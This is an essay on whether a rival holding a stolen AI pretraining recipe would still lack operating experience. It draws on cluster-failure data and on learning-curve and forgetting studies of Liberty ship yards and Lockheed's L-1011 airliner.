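# Learning curves and organizational forgetting as barriers to copying large-scale AI training

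## What a stolen recipe leaves out, and how learning is measured

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text and other data. The recipe is the developer's instructions for that stage, including the model's architecture, the data mix, the settings, the training code and the schedule. A thief can copy a recipe because it is a set of files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible defenses of such secrets into levels.

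The files have to run on a cluster, which is thousands of AI chips wired together to work on one job for weeks or months. Parts of a large cluster break every day, and a company that has trained several large models has practice keeping one running. Operating experience means whatever an organization can do because it has run large training jobs before, whether or not anyone has written it down. The question is what a rival that has the whole recipe and the chips must still learn by running clusters itself, and how long that takes. Economists and engineers have asked much the same about factories since the 1930s, and two of their equations let us measure the answer, or come close.

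### A training run and its faults

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, every chip works on its share of the model and the data, then the chips exchange results, and none can continue until all have finished. In the design most developers use, a single failed chip therefore halts the job. The operators or their software then replace the broken machine, restart every chip and load the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The cluster loses any work it did after that checkpoint.

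Size makes this much worse. Take a part that fails on average once in five years, or about every 43,800 hours. With 16,000 such parts, one fails every 2.7 hours. With 100,000, one fails every 26 minutes, and *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that passes data between chips, cites an estimate of under half an hour for network links alone. Five years is realistic. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every five to six years.

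Restarts also get slower as the cluster grows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports that reconnecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At the larger size, it puts the whole recovery at up to 10 minutes and the time between failures at 18 minutes. That leaves 8 useful minutes in every 18, so the effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes progress that is kept, is 44 percent. Meta had kept 95 to 97 percent on a job with 32,000 chips, so it still had a good deal to work out at three times that size.

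How often to save a copy of the model during training is a small example of what a rival could and could not steal. Meta's engineers explain the tradeoff in a post for PyTorch, an open-source library for training models. Each failure wipes out, on average, half an interval's work, and each save makes the chips pause. In their example, with three failures a day and a 15-second pause, saving about every 15 minutes minimizes the lost time, at about 46 minutes a day. If failures came every 18 minutes and the pause stayed the same, the best interval would drop to three minutes and the loss would rise to four hours a day, not counting time spent restarting. A rival could copy the formula, but the failure rate and pause length are specific to each cluster, and operators learn them by running it.

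Those faults stop the job and leave some trace, but others are harder to find. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a case in which one chip went bad and every machine froze on network traffic at almost the same moment without reporting an error. The job timed out after ten minutes. Engineers ran standard tests but reproduced the fault only when they trained a small model across several machines for more than six hours. Other faults just slow one machine down, but that slows the whole cluster because all the chips wait for the slowest.

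Silent data corruption is even worse, because faulty hardware returns a wrong number without an error message and training continues with it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause in Meta's 54 days and an estimated one event every week or two in Google's training of Gemini. In the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers. All 37 came from seven machines, yet investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible sign was that 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

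Software can go wrong just as quietly. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account of training a small model, describes a restart after one trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model was doing worse than the team expected because chips that shared the work of each layer had all started from the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The episode is mixed evidence on how much a thief would miss. To suspect a bug, the team needed a sense of how good the model should have been by then. But the fix is now in the code, so a thief who copies the code gets it without having to find the bug. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" but also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model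 like Llama 3.

### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. The curve he started is now standard in economics, and Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes it as

L = A·E^β

L is the labor that one unit takes, A is the labor for the first unit, E is experience (in the simplest version, the number of units built so far) and β is a negative number. Doubling E multiplies L by 2^β, so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^β. Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt 20 percent as the usual learning rate for aircraft, which makes β about −0.32. If the first airplane takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Each further 20 percent cut requires a larger number of additional airplanes.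 In Hirschmann's (1964) example, the hundredth airplane takes 80 percent of the labor of the fiftieth, so the firm has to build fifty more airplanes to get the same 20 percent cut that it first got by building one more.

Comparing published learning rates can mislead, because they may not measure the same thing. The US Air Force thesis *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points out that Wright's own curve described the average labor over all the airplanes built so far. On that definition, if the first airplane took 100 hours, a value of 80 hours at the second means that the second alone took 60.

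Learning rates also vary widely. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which doubling output left unit cost at 55 to 108 percent of its earlier level, so cost rose in some of them. Costs can also fall for reasons other than practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American production in World War II as a natural experiment and attributed about half of the fall in cost to experience and half to a trend over time. If something similar holds for AI, a latecomer gets part of the improvement just by starting when chips and software are better.

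### Workers and engineers

Benkard separates two kinds of learning by type of industry. In labor-intensive work such as building aircraft and ships, workers get faster by repeating a task. In capital-intensive work such as making chemicals and semiconductors, engineers study the output and repeatedly make small changes to the process. AI training is much closer to semiconductor manufacturing, because machines do the labor and a small staff adjusts how they do it.

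Even in aircraft manufacturing, the gains may have come from the production system rather than from the workers' own learning. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines the records of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, where the labor per airframe fell from about 143,000 hours in September 1941 to about 15,000 in August 1944. Skilled men left for the war or for supervisors' jobs, and the plant reached its peak with workers who mostly had a year or two of factory experience. Mishina attributes the learning to the production system, in which parts fitted the first time, scheduling was tighter, and there were written procedures for when a tool broke.

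This partly helps a would-be copier, because procedures and scripts are easier to steal than a riveter's manual skill. It also means that the length of a firm's production record is an unreliable guide to its skill. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argue that the learning curve in chipmaking is the result of deliberate engineering work rather than a by-product of production volume. A rival that studies every failure closely could learn more from one training run than a careless firm learns from three.

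Even so, some knowledge is lost when a process is copied. Hatch and Mowery found that part of what engineers learn while developing a chip process is specific to the development site and is lost when the firm moves the process to a factory, though duplicating the equipment at both sites reduces the loss. Lapré describes a tire-cord plant where some improvement projects explained why a change should work but not how to make it work on the factory floor. Those projects, many of them from the company's central research staff, slowed the reduction of waste, while projects that supplied both the reason and the method sped it up. When the firm tried to replicate its best production line at its other plants, the results fell short of expectations. A stolen recipe is better than an untested theory because it has worked at full scale, though on somebody else's cluster.

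### Forgetting

In Wright's equation an airplane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. Benkard uses a correction that Argote, Beckman and Epple introduced in 1990:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is now an experience stock, q(t−1) is last month's output, and δ is the retention factor, the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the model reduces to Wright's version. A firm can lose experience even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave or move to other jobs within the firm, and routines lapse when nobody uses them.

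Suppose δ is 0.96, the value Benkard estimated for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, and a producer with a stock of 100 makes four units a month. Each month it loses four and gains four, so the stock stays at 100. If the producer then stops for a year, the stock falls to 100 × 0.96^12, or about 61, and with β at −0.32 the next unit takes 17 percent more labor than the last one before the stop. After another year at four units a month, the stock has recovered to only 76.

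Forgetting also reduces an established producer's lead. If that producer and a newcomer make the same number of units each month, the gap between their stocks of experience shrinks by 4 percent a month and halves in about 17 months, because the firm with more experience loses more of it each month. Without forgetting (δ = 1), the gap would stay the same size but become smaller relative to the firms' growing stocks. A high rate of forgetting therefore hurts firms that pause production but helps those that start late and keep producing.

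Measuring δ requires a record of uneven production. Benkard warns that when output is smooth, the same data can fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting.

### What to count in AI training

Neither side of Wright's equation has an obvious counterpart in pretraining. Experience, on one side, could be counted in several units. The recurring 32,000-chip job at Meta amounts to one job, 678 unexpected interruptions, or roughly 295,000 server-days (one server running for one day). The last figure follows from the rate Salpekar and colleagues give, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Server-days are probably the best general measure, because failed memory, bad cables and hung jobs, and the chances to learn from them, increase roughly in proportion to the number of machines and days.

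Cumulative totals such as server-days miss the jump in difficulty that comes with size. Mishina found that the Boeing plant's highest monthly output to date explained its labor hours better than the total number of bombers built. The plant learned when it had to raise monthly output above its previous peak. Lapré knew of only two studies that had compared total output, elapsed time and highest output to date, and in both, highest output was the best measure. That is limited evidence, but the idea suits AI training, where the equivalent measure would be the largest cluster a developer has kept running. A firm with a million server-days on small clusters may be less ready to run 100,000 chips than one with fewer days on large clusters.

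Measuring learning also requires a unit cost. Because the cluster is the main expense, cluster time per hour of useful training is a better choice than labor hours. It equals 1 divided by effective training time, or about 1.04 hours at 96 percent and 2.3 hours at 44 percent. The number of interruptions per 1,000 server-days and the minutes each recovery takes help explain the result. Model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic, measures the separate skill of making the code fast while the job is running.

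These measures are easy to misread. The drop from 96 to 44 percent between Meta's two figures reflects a change in the size of the job, but it can look like catastrophic forgetting when the figures are ordered by cluster size. Companies also differ in what they count as lost time. In the PyTorch post, Meta's engineers count start-up, compiling and shutdown against effective training time. By that definition, the company passed 90 percent for offline training only at the end of 2025, after more than 40 separate improvements. A run with a bad random seed can also score very well on these measures until the team discards it.

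The deeper difficulty is that a developer makes few large models and no two are alike. Boeing built 6,981 B-17s, which is more than twelve doublings of cumulative output, while eight large training runs make only three. The chips, model size and architecture may all change between runs, so only a share of the old experience (the spillover, written θ) counts towards the new run. Wright also had little data, fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another, but his airplanes at least resembled each other. The curve fits best for the parts of a training run that repeat almost identically, such as the hundreds of recoveries from machine failures. Developers have to judge whether a half-trained model is as good as it should be only a few times in a run, in a different form each time, and a count of server-days is a poor guide to who can do it.

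## Liberty ships: yards that built the same design in wartime

American shipyards in World War II produced a long run of nearly identical ships, while AI developers have no comparable run of products. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of expanding the merchant fleet, chose a standard cargo ship called the Liberty. Over four years, 16 yards delivered 2,580 of them, the longest production run of any ship design up to that time. Since every yard had the same plans, the differences in labor between yards, and between a yard's first ship and its hundredth, had to come from something other than the design.

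A yard's output depended on how many ways it had, the berths where hulls are built before launch, and on how long each hull stayed on one. Most yards shortened that time by doing much of the work in a prefabrication area, where workers welded steel plates into large sections that cranes then lifted onto the hull. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labor, so workers had many chances to learn by repetition. Most of the workforce was new to the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* gives 168,000 shipyard workers in June 1940 and 1,723,000 in December 1943, so at least nine in ten of the later workers had joined in between.

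### How far hours and building times fell

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected figures for the four largest yards from wartime records in the National Archives.

| Yard | Labor hours: first ship | Labor hours: best ship | Labor hours: last ship | Days: first ship | Days: fastest ship | Days: last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 31 | 48 |
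| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 25 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield (Baltimore) | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 28 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 20 | 25 |

The table leaves out a ship that Richmond built in seven days as a publicity stunt. The yards used 66 to 77 percent less labor on their best ships than on their first. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941 and delivered its record ship 25 months later, in June 1943. In all four yards the last Liberty took more labor than the best one, and someone fitting a statistical model can easily mistake a rise like that for forgetting.

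Allen Searle, who brought these gains to economists' attention in 1945, found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut labor hours per ship by 12 to 24 percent, a range that includes Wright's 20 percent for aircraft. Leonard Rapping (1965), in *Learning and World War II Production Functions*, then tried to separate experience from the size of the yard and its workforce. He fitted this equation to data from 15 yards:

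y = A·e^(λt)·W^a·H^b·Y^c

Here y is the tonnage a yard delivered in a month, W is its number of ways, H is hours worked, Y is all the tonnage it had delivered before, and the term with t picks up any steady improvement over time. Over six versions of the equation, c averaged 0.23, so a doubling of past output went with about 17 percent more output from the same ways and labor. Calendar time made no significant difference once past output was in the equation, so general technical progress did not seem to explain the gain. The economist Robert Lucas later praised "the cleanness of the experiment."

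### A very high estimate of forgetting

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used the same wartime program to study whether experience lasts. It replaced total past output with a measure of experience that allows for forgetting, added labor turnover, and tested whether one yard's production helped another.

They concluded that experience depreciates rapidly and that a yard's total past output substantially overstates the experience it still has. César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only 3 to 14 percent of its experience. Even a yard that kept building at a steady rate would gain little from a long history, because its stock of experience would level off at the equivalent of four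 to seven months' output.

The evidence for transfer between yards was mixed. Yards that began production later started out more productive than the early yards had, so they seem to have benefited from what the early yards had learned. But Argote and colleagues found no sign that yards kept benefiting from experience at other yards once they were producing.

Both this study and Rapping's measured a yard's capital by its number of shipways. That number barely changed at most yards, even as they added cranes, buildings and welding machines.

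### New equipment and cracked hulls

The additions were large. At Calship, the commission approved about $9 million in early 1941 for 14 ways and supporting facilities, a third of what it eventually authorized there. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, it approved another $2.8 million for a bigger prefabrication plant and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved $1.9 million for more welding equipment and for cranes that could lift larger sections. Equipment also varied between yards. In a comparison of seven, the four with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per way, and the other three had 27.

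At Calship, equipment and experience grew so closely together that a regression can hardly separate their effects. Thompson found a correlation of 0.91 between total ships built and total capital authorized (both in logarithms). When he estimated Rapping's equation for this yard, the exponent on past output was 0.30. When he replaced past output with authorized capital, the exponent was 0.34. Capital was less closely correlated with calendar time, at 0.72, which may also explain why calendar time had seemed not to matter. An equation that contained both past output and calendar time would tend to attribute the effect of new equipment to experience.

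The equipment may itself have been a product of learning, since managers who have built fifty ships know which crane they need. Thompson counters that the major investments followed sudden increases in orders. The January 1942 money came on the same day as a contract for 109 more ships, in the wave of orders after Pearl Harbor, and the June money came on the same day as a contract for 60. This timing is good evidence about what triggered the spending, but weaker evidence about who worked out what to buy. The commission's vice-chairman, Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, told Congress that additional spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted."

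The earliest ships were built in unfinished yards. Calship laid its first keel less than five months after construction of the yard began. The South Portland yard in Maine had four ships under way by January 1942, but only five of its seven planned cranes had arrived, and only three of those worked. Crews without cranes or prefabrication buildings had to assemble more of the ship by hand on the ways. Vickery estimated that it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing." The change was quite sharp at Calship, where the twentieth ship took 157 days and the twenty-first, begun two weeks later, took 119.

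Thompson combined these factors to explain Calship's gains. He attributed a 45 percent cut in hours per ship during the first year to the completion of the yard, and a 70 percent cut by the end of the program to later investment. Growth in the workforce added 30 percent to hours per ship. On average, only about 5 percent of the reduction remained unexplained, so he concluded that learning by doing could explain almost none of it.

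His method was unlikely to detect learning, though. He attributed the entire gain on the first 20 ships to the fact that the yard was still being built. Those ships account for more than four of the roughly eight doublings in Calship's Liberty output, and they come where a learning curve is steepest. For the later ships, he tried to avoid errors in the capital data by estimating capital's effect from only the part of its growth that past output and the calendar could predict. That works only if experience has no direct effect on labor hours, which is the point in dispute. The resulting estimate, that 1 percent more capital cuts hours by 1.6 percent, is suspiciously large and may well include some learning. An ordinary 20 percent learning curve would also predict that hours fell by about half between the twentieth ship and the 180th, which is not far from the actual drop. Equipment could therefore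 account for most of Calship's gains, but so could some mixture of equipment and practice.

Thompson (2001), the published version with the same title, reached a more modest conclusion. He reports that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to the new capital data, and that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by sacrificing quality.

Quality suffered, sometimes severely. In January 1943 a day-old tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered less serious ones. The design and the welding both contributed. Some welders, tempted by bonuses for fast work, filled joints with loose metal and welded over the top, a practice known as slugging. Early in 1942, the agency that coordinated safety inspections had told yards that finishing ships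 quickly was more important than full durability.

Using Calship's records, Thompson found that the ships that took the least labor were the most likely to crack. In his model, a ship that took 1.25 million hours of direct labor had almost no chance of a fracture in two and a half years of service. A ship that took 350,000 hours had about a one in three chance, or one in ten after design changes in the spring of 1943. But poor quality explains very little of the fall in labor hours. When he counted repairs and lost service as extra labor, using costs that were partly guesswork, they never added more than 3 percent of the hours the first ship had taken.

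Someone who draws a learning curve for AI clusters could make the same mistakes. Each new training run usually has newer chips, a better network and more spare machines than the developer's last one, so the developer's experience in server-days grows along with its spending. If interruptions per 1,000 server-days halve between two runs, part of the improvement may come from equipment that a rival could buy. Operators of a new cluster may also be replacing bad cables and weak chips during its first weeks, much as the first Liberty crews worked around missing cranes, and the failure rate will then fall whoever runs the cluster. A fairer test would compare a practiced team with a new one on the same generation of hardware, after both clusters had settled down. It would also have to check the finished model, because a team can raise its effective training time by skipping hardware checks and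 training through errors.

### Forgetting on better data

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the archive records to estimate the rate of forgetting. His estimates were much smaller than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate may well be zero. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimates as 3 to 6 percent a month and says that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only near the top of the range, since a yard losing 6 percent a month would have 48 percent left after a year, while one losing 3 percent would have 69 percent.

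The new data let Thompson account for what each yard was building. Until April 1943 Calship built only standard Liberties. It then added 30 tankers, which made its labor hours erratic for a while, and later moved to the Victory ship, which was heavier and more complicated. If an analyst treats all that tonnage as the same product, productivity seems to fall just when the yard has the most experience, and a model that allows for forgetting can fit the fall by discounting older experience. New equipment may have distorted the earlier model's results in a similar way. Calship got most of its new capital for Liberties by January 1943, so its gains from new equipment would have slowed while total output kept rising, flattening the learning curve in a way that also looks like forgetting.

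Thompson also examined how forgetting was related to labor turnover, a plausible cause in an industry whose workforce had grown tenfold in three and a half years. If the yards forgot almost nothing, the workers who left cannot have taken much experience with them, and most of it must have been in the layout, prefabrication methods and schedules, or with the workers who stayed. Mishina gives a similar explanation for the B-17 plant, where productivity rose while skilled men left. A pretraining team is more vulnerable to turnover than a shipyard because it is far smaller, and the only person who has seen a certain fault before may leave.

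Shipyard welders are a poor stand-in for AI engineers. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers a somewhat closer group, the staff of an architectural engineering firm. Seven years of project data showed virtually no loss of knowledge, and the firm learned faster as it gained experience. This finding comes from only one firm, but it adds to the doubts that a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month is typical.

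How long a copier would stay behind depends on which of these estimates is right. If a newcomer matches an established producer's monthly output, the gap between their experience stocks halves every two to four months when 15 to 25 percent of experience is lost each month, but takes 11 to 23 months to halve when the loss is 3 to 6 percent. The better data on the Liberty yards therefore suggest that experience lasts longer, which favors the established producer, but the data on equipment suggest that experience matters less.

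### What traveled with the plans

Each of the four yards had the plans from the beginning but still needed more than a million labor hours for its first ship, about three to four times what it needed for its best. The plans were enough to build a working ship, but not to build it cheaply or quickly. Practice accounts for only part of the difference, because some of it came from equipment and from the yards being unfinished when they built their first ships.

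The yards that opened later started out ahead of where the first yards had started with the same design, so they evidently received more than drawings. They could copy layouts and prefabrication methods that others had already tried. Some may also have opened with better equipment, which a count of shipways would not show. The commission used the fastest builders' records to push the other yards. Vickery also traveled from yard to yard telling each one what the others were doing better, which no one would do for a company working from stolen files.

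Whether yards kept learning from one another after they opened is less settled than the 1990 result suggests. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found with a new data set that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth in wartime shipbuilding, and may have contributed more than conventional learning did. They also found that the spillover from one yard to another was small, but small spillovers can add up when there are many yards. Suppose 16 yards have each built 100 ships, and a yard learns 7 percent as much from another yard's ship as from one of its own. It then learns as much from each other yard as from 7 of its own ships, and as much from all 15 as from 105, slightly more than the 100 it has built.

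That arithmetic is discouraging for a company that steals from one developer and learns nothing from anyone else. The prospects are better if the company also reads published papers, hires experienced people and talks to equipment suppliers, because many small spillovers add up. The stolen recipe puts the company in roughly the position of a late-opening yard. It gets every improvement the developer had written into the code by the day of the theft, but has to find later ones itself.

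Calship's dates give a rough idea of how long the rest might take. The yard took 25 months to go from its first keel to its best ship, and it was probably still incomplete for about the first eight. The other 17 months include whatever the yard still had to learn by practice, but also the two large additions of equipment in 1942, so a company that could buy everything at the start might need less time.

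## Lockheed's L-1011: an airliner that became harder to build

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner with three engines, is a much better guide than the Liberty yards to what a producer loses when orders fall, because the yards were supplying a war and seldom lacked orders. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, in competition with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Demand swung so sharply that annual output ranged from 4 planes to 42. The price rarely covered even the cost of building one more plane, and the program lost several billion dollars.

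Benkard obtained Lockheed's count of the labor hours spent on each plane, which is complete for 238 planes. The count covers fabrication, assembly and flight testing at the company's California plants, but not the wings, tails and doors, which came from elsewhere. For more than four years the hours fell much as Wright would have expected. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Lockheed then became less efficient even as it built more L-1011s, and the hours rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980.

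An ordinary learning curve cannot turn upward like that. Benkard fitted one to the first 112 planes and got a very close fit, with a learning rate of 30 percent. When he fitted it to all 238, the rate dropped to 18 percent and the curve missed both the low point and the rise that followed.

### Two stocks of experience

Benkard thought the L-1011 became harder to build because Lockheed had lost experience while production was slow, and because some of its old experience was of no use for the L-1011-500, a new version it started building in 1978. The earlier versions all had the same fuselage and differed mainly in engines, fuel tanks and landing gear. The -500 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different arrangement of the galley and cargo hold. It made up a fifth of all L-1011s.

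His equation for labor is Wright's, written in logarithms, with one addition:

ln L = ln A + β ln E + γ ln S

S is the production rate at the time, so γ picks up any gain or loss from simply running the line faster. E is the experience stock, and there are two of them, one for each fuselage:

E₁(t) = δE₁(t−1) + q₁(t−1) + θq₅₀₀(t−1)

E₅₀₀(t) = δE₅₀₀(t−1) + q₅₀₀(t−1) + θq₁(t−1)

Here q₁ and q₅₀₀ are the numbers of long and short planes finished in a month. Each plane finished in the previous month adds 1 to the stock for its own type and θ, the spillover, to the stock for the other type. If θ is 1, the two stocks are identical.

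High costs can also slow production, which makes it harder to tell how much slow production raised costs. If a problem on the line made planes more expensive to build, Lockheed might raise its price, sell fewer and cut output. Benkard therefore relied on changes in output that he could trace to things outside Lockheed's control, such as world income, the price of oil and American manufacturing wages.

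He estimated δ at 0.96 a month, with a standard error of only 0.003. At that rate, 61 percent of experience survives a year. In other versions of the model, δ was as low as 0.946, at which 51 percent survives. These losses are heavy, but far smaller than those Argote and colleagues estimated for the Liberty yards. Thompson later revised the Liberty estimate sharply downward.

The estimated learning rate is high, at 35 to 40 percent for each doubling of the stock, but a plant producing at a steady rate has to double that rate, and keep it there, to double its stock. This is because the stock levels off at q/(1−δ), or 25 months' output when δ is 0.96, however many planes the plant has built in all. That is about 88 planes for a plant building 42 a year, and about 8 for one building 4 a year. If a plant that had settled at 42 a year cut back to 4, Benkard's figures imply that each plane would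 take about 31 percent more labor after one year and 69 percent more after two.

He put θ at 0.70. The first -500 therefore had 70 percent as much experience behind it as another -1 would have had, and took about 25 percent more labor. If Lockheed had split its output equally between the two versions, both would have continued to need about 11 percent more labor than a single version built at the same total rate.

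Benkard reasonably treats 70 percent as an upper limit on the experience that carries over between different aircraft programs, since these two planes were closely related and built in the same plants. A developer that moves to new chips and a new architecture is probably changing more than Lockheed did, so it may keep less of its earlier experience.

The estimates of the two parameters also depend on each other. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over to the -500, his estimate of δ fell to 0.952. The -500 arrived while hours were already rising, so under that assumption forgetting had to account for the whole increase.

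### Other reasons the hours might have risen

A strike does not seem to explain the rise. The machinists' union struck for the last three months of 1977, around planes 148 to 150, when the rise was just beginning. But production was very low at the time anyway, and the second peak came more than two years after the strike ended. Benkard tried several ways of including the strike in his equations, and none of them helped.

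The second peak in hours per plane came at the second peak in output, which counts against another possible explanation, that Lockheed kept workers on the payroll with too little to do. If it had, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest.

Benkard tested several other explanations by adding them to the ordinary learning curve. Every version after the first also allows for the production rate. The last column of the table compares each version's squared errors with the total variation in labor hours. Benkard warns that, with his method, this comparison is only a rough measure of fit.

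| Version of the model | Learning rate | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Total output only | 18% | 45% |
| With production rate | 21% | 33% |
| With calendar time | 53% | 16% |
| With wages and aluminum prices | 30% | 30% |
| With a penalty after the -500 arrived | 29% | 7% |
| With forgetting, full spillover | 36% | 9% |
| With forgetting, partial spillover | 36% | 7% |

Benkard used the production rate to test for scale effects. A faster line lets workers specialize, but it eventually crowds a plant of fixed size. He found signs of both effects, but they explained little of the rise. He also tested whether speeding up or slowing down production itself took extra labor, and that explained even less.

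Calendar time did better, but only by implying that Lockheed's technology got steadily worse.

Input prices matter here because Benkard's model assumed that a plane needs labor and materials in fixed proportions, since no amount of extra labor will replace an engine. If Lockheed could substitute one for the other, labor hours would depend on the price of each. In the ordinary learning curve, higher wages seemed to make Lockheed use much more labor, which makes little sense. Once Benkard allowed for forgetting, the estimated effects of wages and aluminum prices dropped to nearly zero.

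The strongest alternative explanation is that building two versions at once was awkward. A model that adds a fixed penalty of about 73 percent more labor to every plane built after the -500 was introduced fits the data almost as well as the full model with forgetting. Benkard rejects this explanation because a fixed penalty cannot account for the timing. The labor hours started to rise before the -500 existed, and the -500 itself took more and more labor to build for about two years after its introduction, though the number of versions had not changed.

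That argument is persuasive, but Benkard's statistical test of the same point is much less so. When he added the penalty to the full model, its estimated effect fell to almost nothing, but the standard error was so large (1.92, against an original estimate of 0.55) that the test could hardly have ruled out a large penalty. The tests of input prices in the full model have the same weakness. The better evidence for forgetting is that the estimate of δ barely changed, whatever else he added to the equation.

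### Layoffs and bumping

Lockheed's union contract probably made the losses worse because it gave workers displacement rights, or "bumping" rights. When a job opened up, the company had to fill it from inside if it could, then fill the job that person had left, and so on down the ranks. In a layoff, senior workers took the jobs of junior ones. A single opening could move people in as many as ten positions, and each person had to learn a new job. Managers told Benkard that the company had provoked the 1977 strike to get rid of this rule, but then gave in.

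Other causes were less specific to Lockheed. Laid-off workers found other jobs and did not always come back. Some assemblies took a worker up to four weeks, so even those who stayed might repeat a task only a few times a year, and when production was slow they could forget how to do it.

Large training runs are also infrequent, so an engineer may wait many months to see the same fault again. But Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, where the work is labor-intensive, turnover is fairly high and much of the skill belongs to individual workers. AI training involves far less manual labor. He also suspects that a firm can raise δ by spending money, for instance to keep people on through a slump. His estimate of 0.96 is best read as the result for one company that moved its staff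 around in an unusually disruptive way.

Lockheed twice moved production of another plane, the P-3 naval patrol aircraft. The first move came in the middle of a production run and was disastrous, while the second came between two runs and did little harm. Benkard mentions this only in a footnote, and two moves prove nothing, but the pattern fits industry executives' comments to him that even changes meant to improve efficiency can set a plant back by disrupting routines.

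If experience fades, a company that builds at all should build quickly. Benkard used his estimates to work out how many labor hours other production schedules would have taken. The actual schedule averaged 381,500 hours per plane. Spreading the same planes evenly over the years would have raised the average slightly, to 385,100, because Lockheed would have lost the benefit of its busiest years. Building only one version at the same even pace, about 20 a year, would have lowered it to 373,700. Building that version at 40 a year, and finishing in half the time, would have lowered it to 324,600. Doubling the pace would therefore have saved more than four times as many hours per plane as limiting production to one version, though the estimate leaves out the cost of storing planes nobody had ordered yet. By the same logic, a latecomer to AI training that runs several large jobs in quick succession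 would retain more of what it learned than one that runs them years apart.

### Strikes and missing parts

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that Benkard and others have overstated forgetting because their data left out ordinary problems on the factory floor. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had seen such problems first-hand in the 1980s as economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analyzed the cost of building the MD-80 airliner.

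*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) uses strikes to test whether an organization keeps its knowledge when its workers are away. During a strike the workers may get rusty, but supervisors and managers take their places on the line. If the organization keeps its knowledge, costs should rise only a little and soon return to their usual level. Costs for both the MD-80 and the L-1011 followed this pattern around the time of strikes.

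Benkard and his critics agree that strikes did little lasting damage. Benkard concludes that the 1977 strike cannot explain the rise in hours, while his critics conclude that the organization did not forget.

In Benkard's model, with δ at 0.96, a plant that stops completely for three months loses about 12 percent of its stock of experience, and its next plane takes about 8 percent more labor. A slight increase after a strike therefore roughly fits the model. The quick recovery fits less well, because at a steady rate of production half of that extra labor should still be there 17 months later. But a strike is a mild test of the model, because strikers mostly go back to the jobs they left, while a layoff under bumping rules sends many people to jobs they have never done.

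The other part of the argument is about missing variables. Kleiner and colleagues built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that urgently needs a spare part may insist that the manufacturer take it from an unfinished plane. According to Clement, the model closely followed the MD-80's actual costs, including a rise as the company increased production to meet new orders. Benkard attributes this kind of rise to forgetting.

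They had no record of parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a stand-in. With that included, forgetting played a much smaller part, though they did not conclude that there was none. Kleiner and colleagues still call it "important and interesting."

Shortages can raise costs. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* examines an aircraft plant whose workers were not on strike but whose supplier's machinists were. Assembly costs rose by 47 percent during the strike and stayed high for months. But the plant also began mass layoffs 26 days after the strike started, so lost experience could account for some of the lingering cost.

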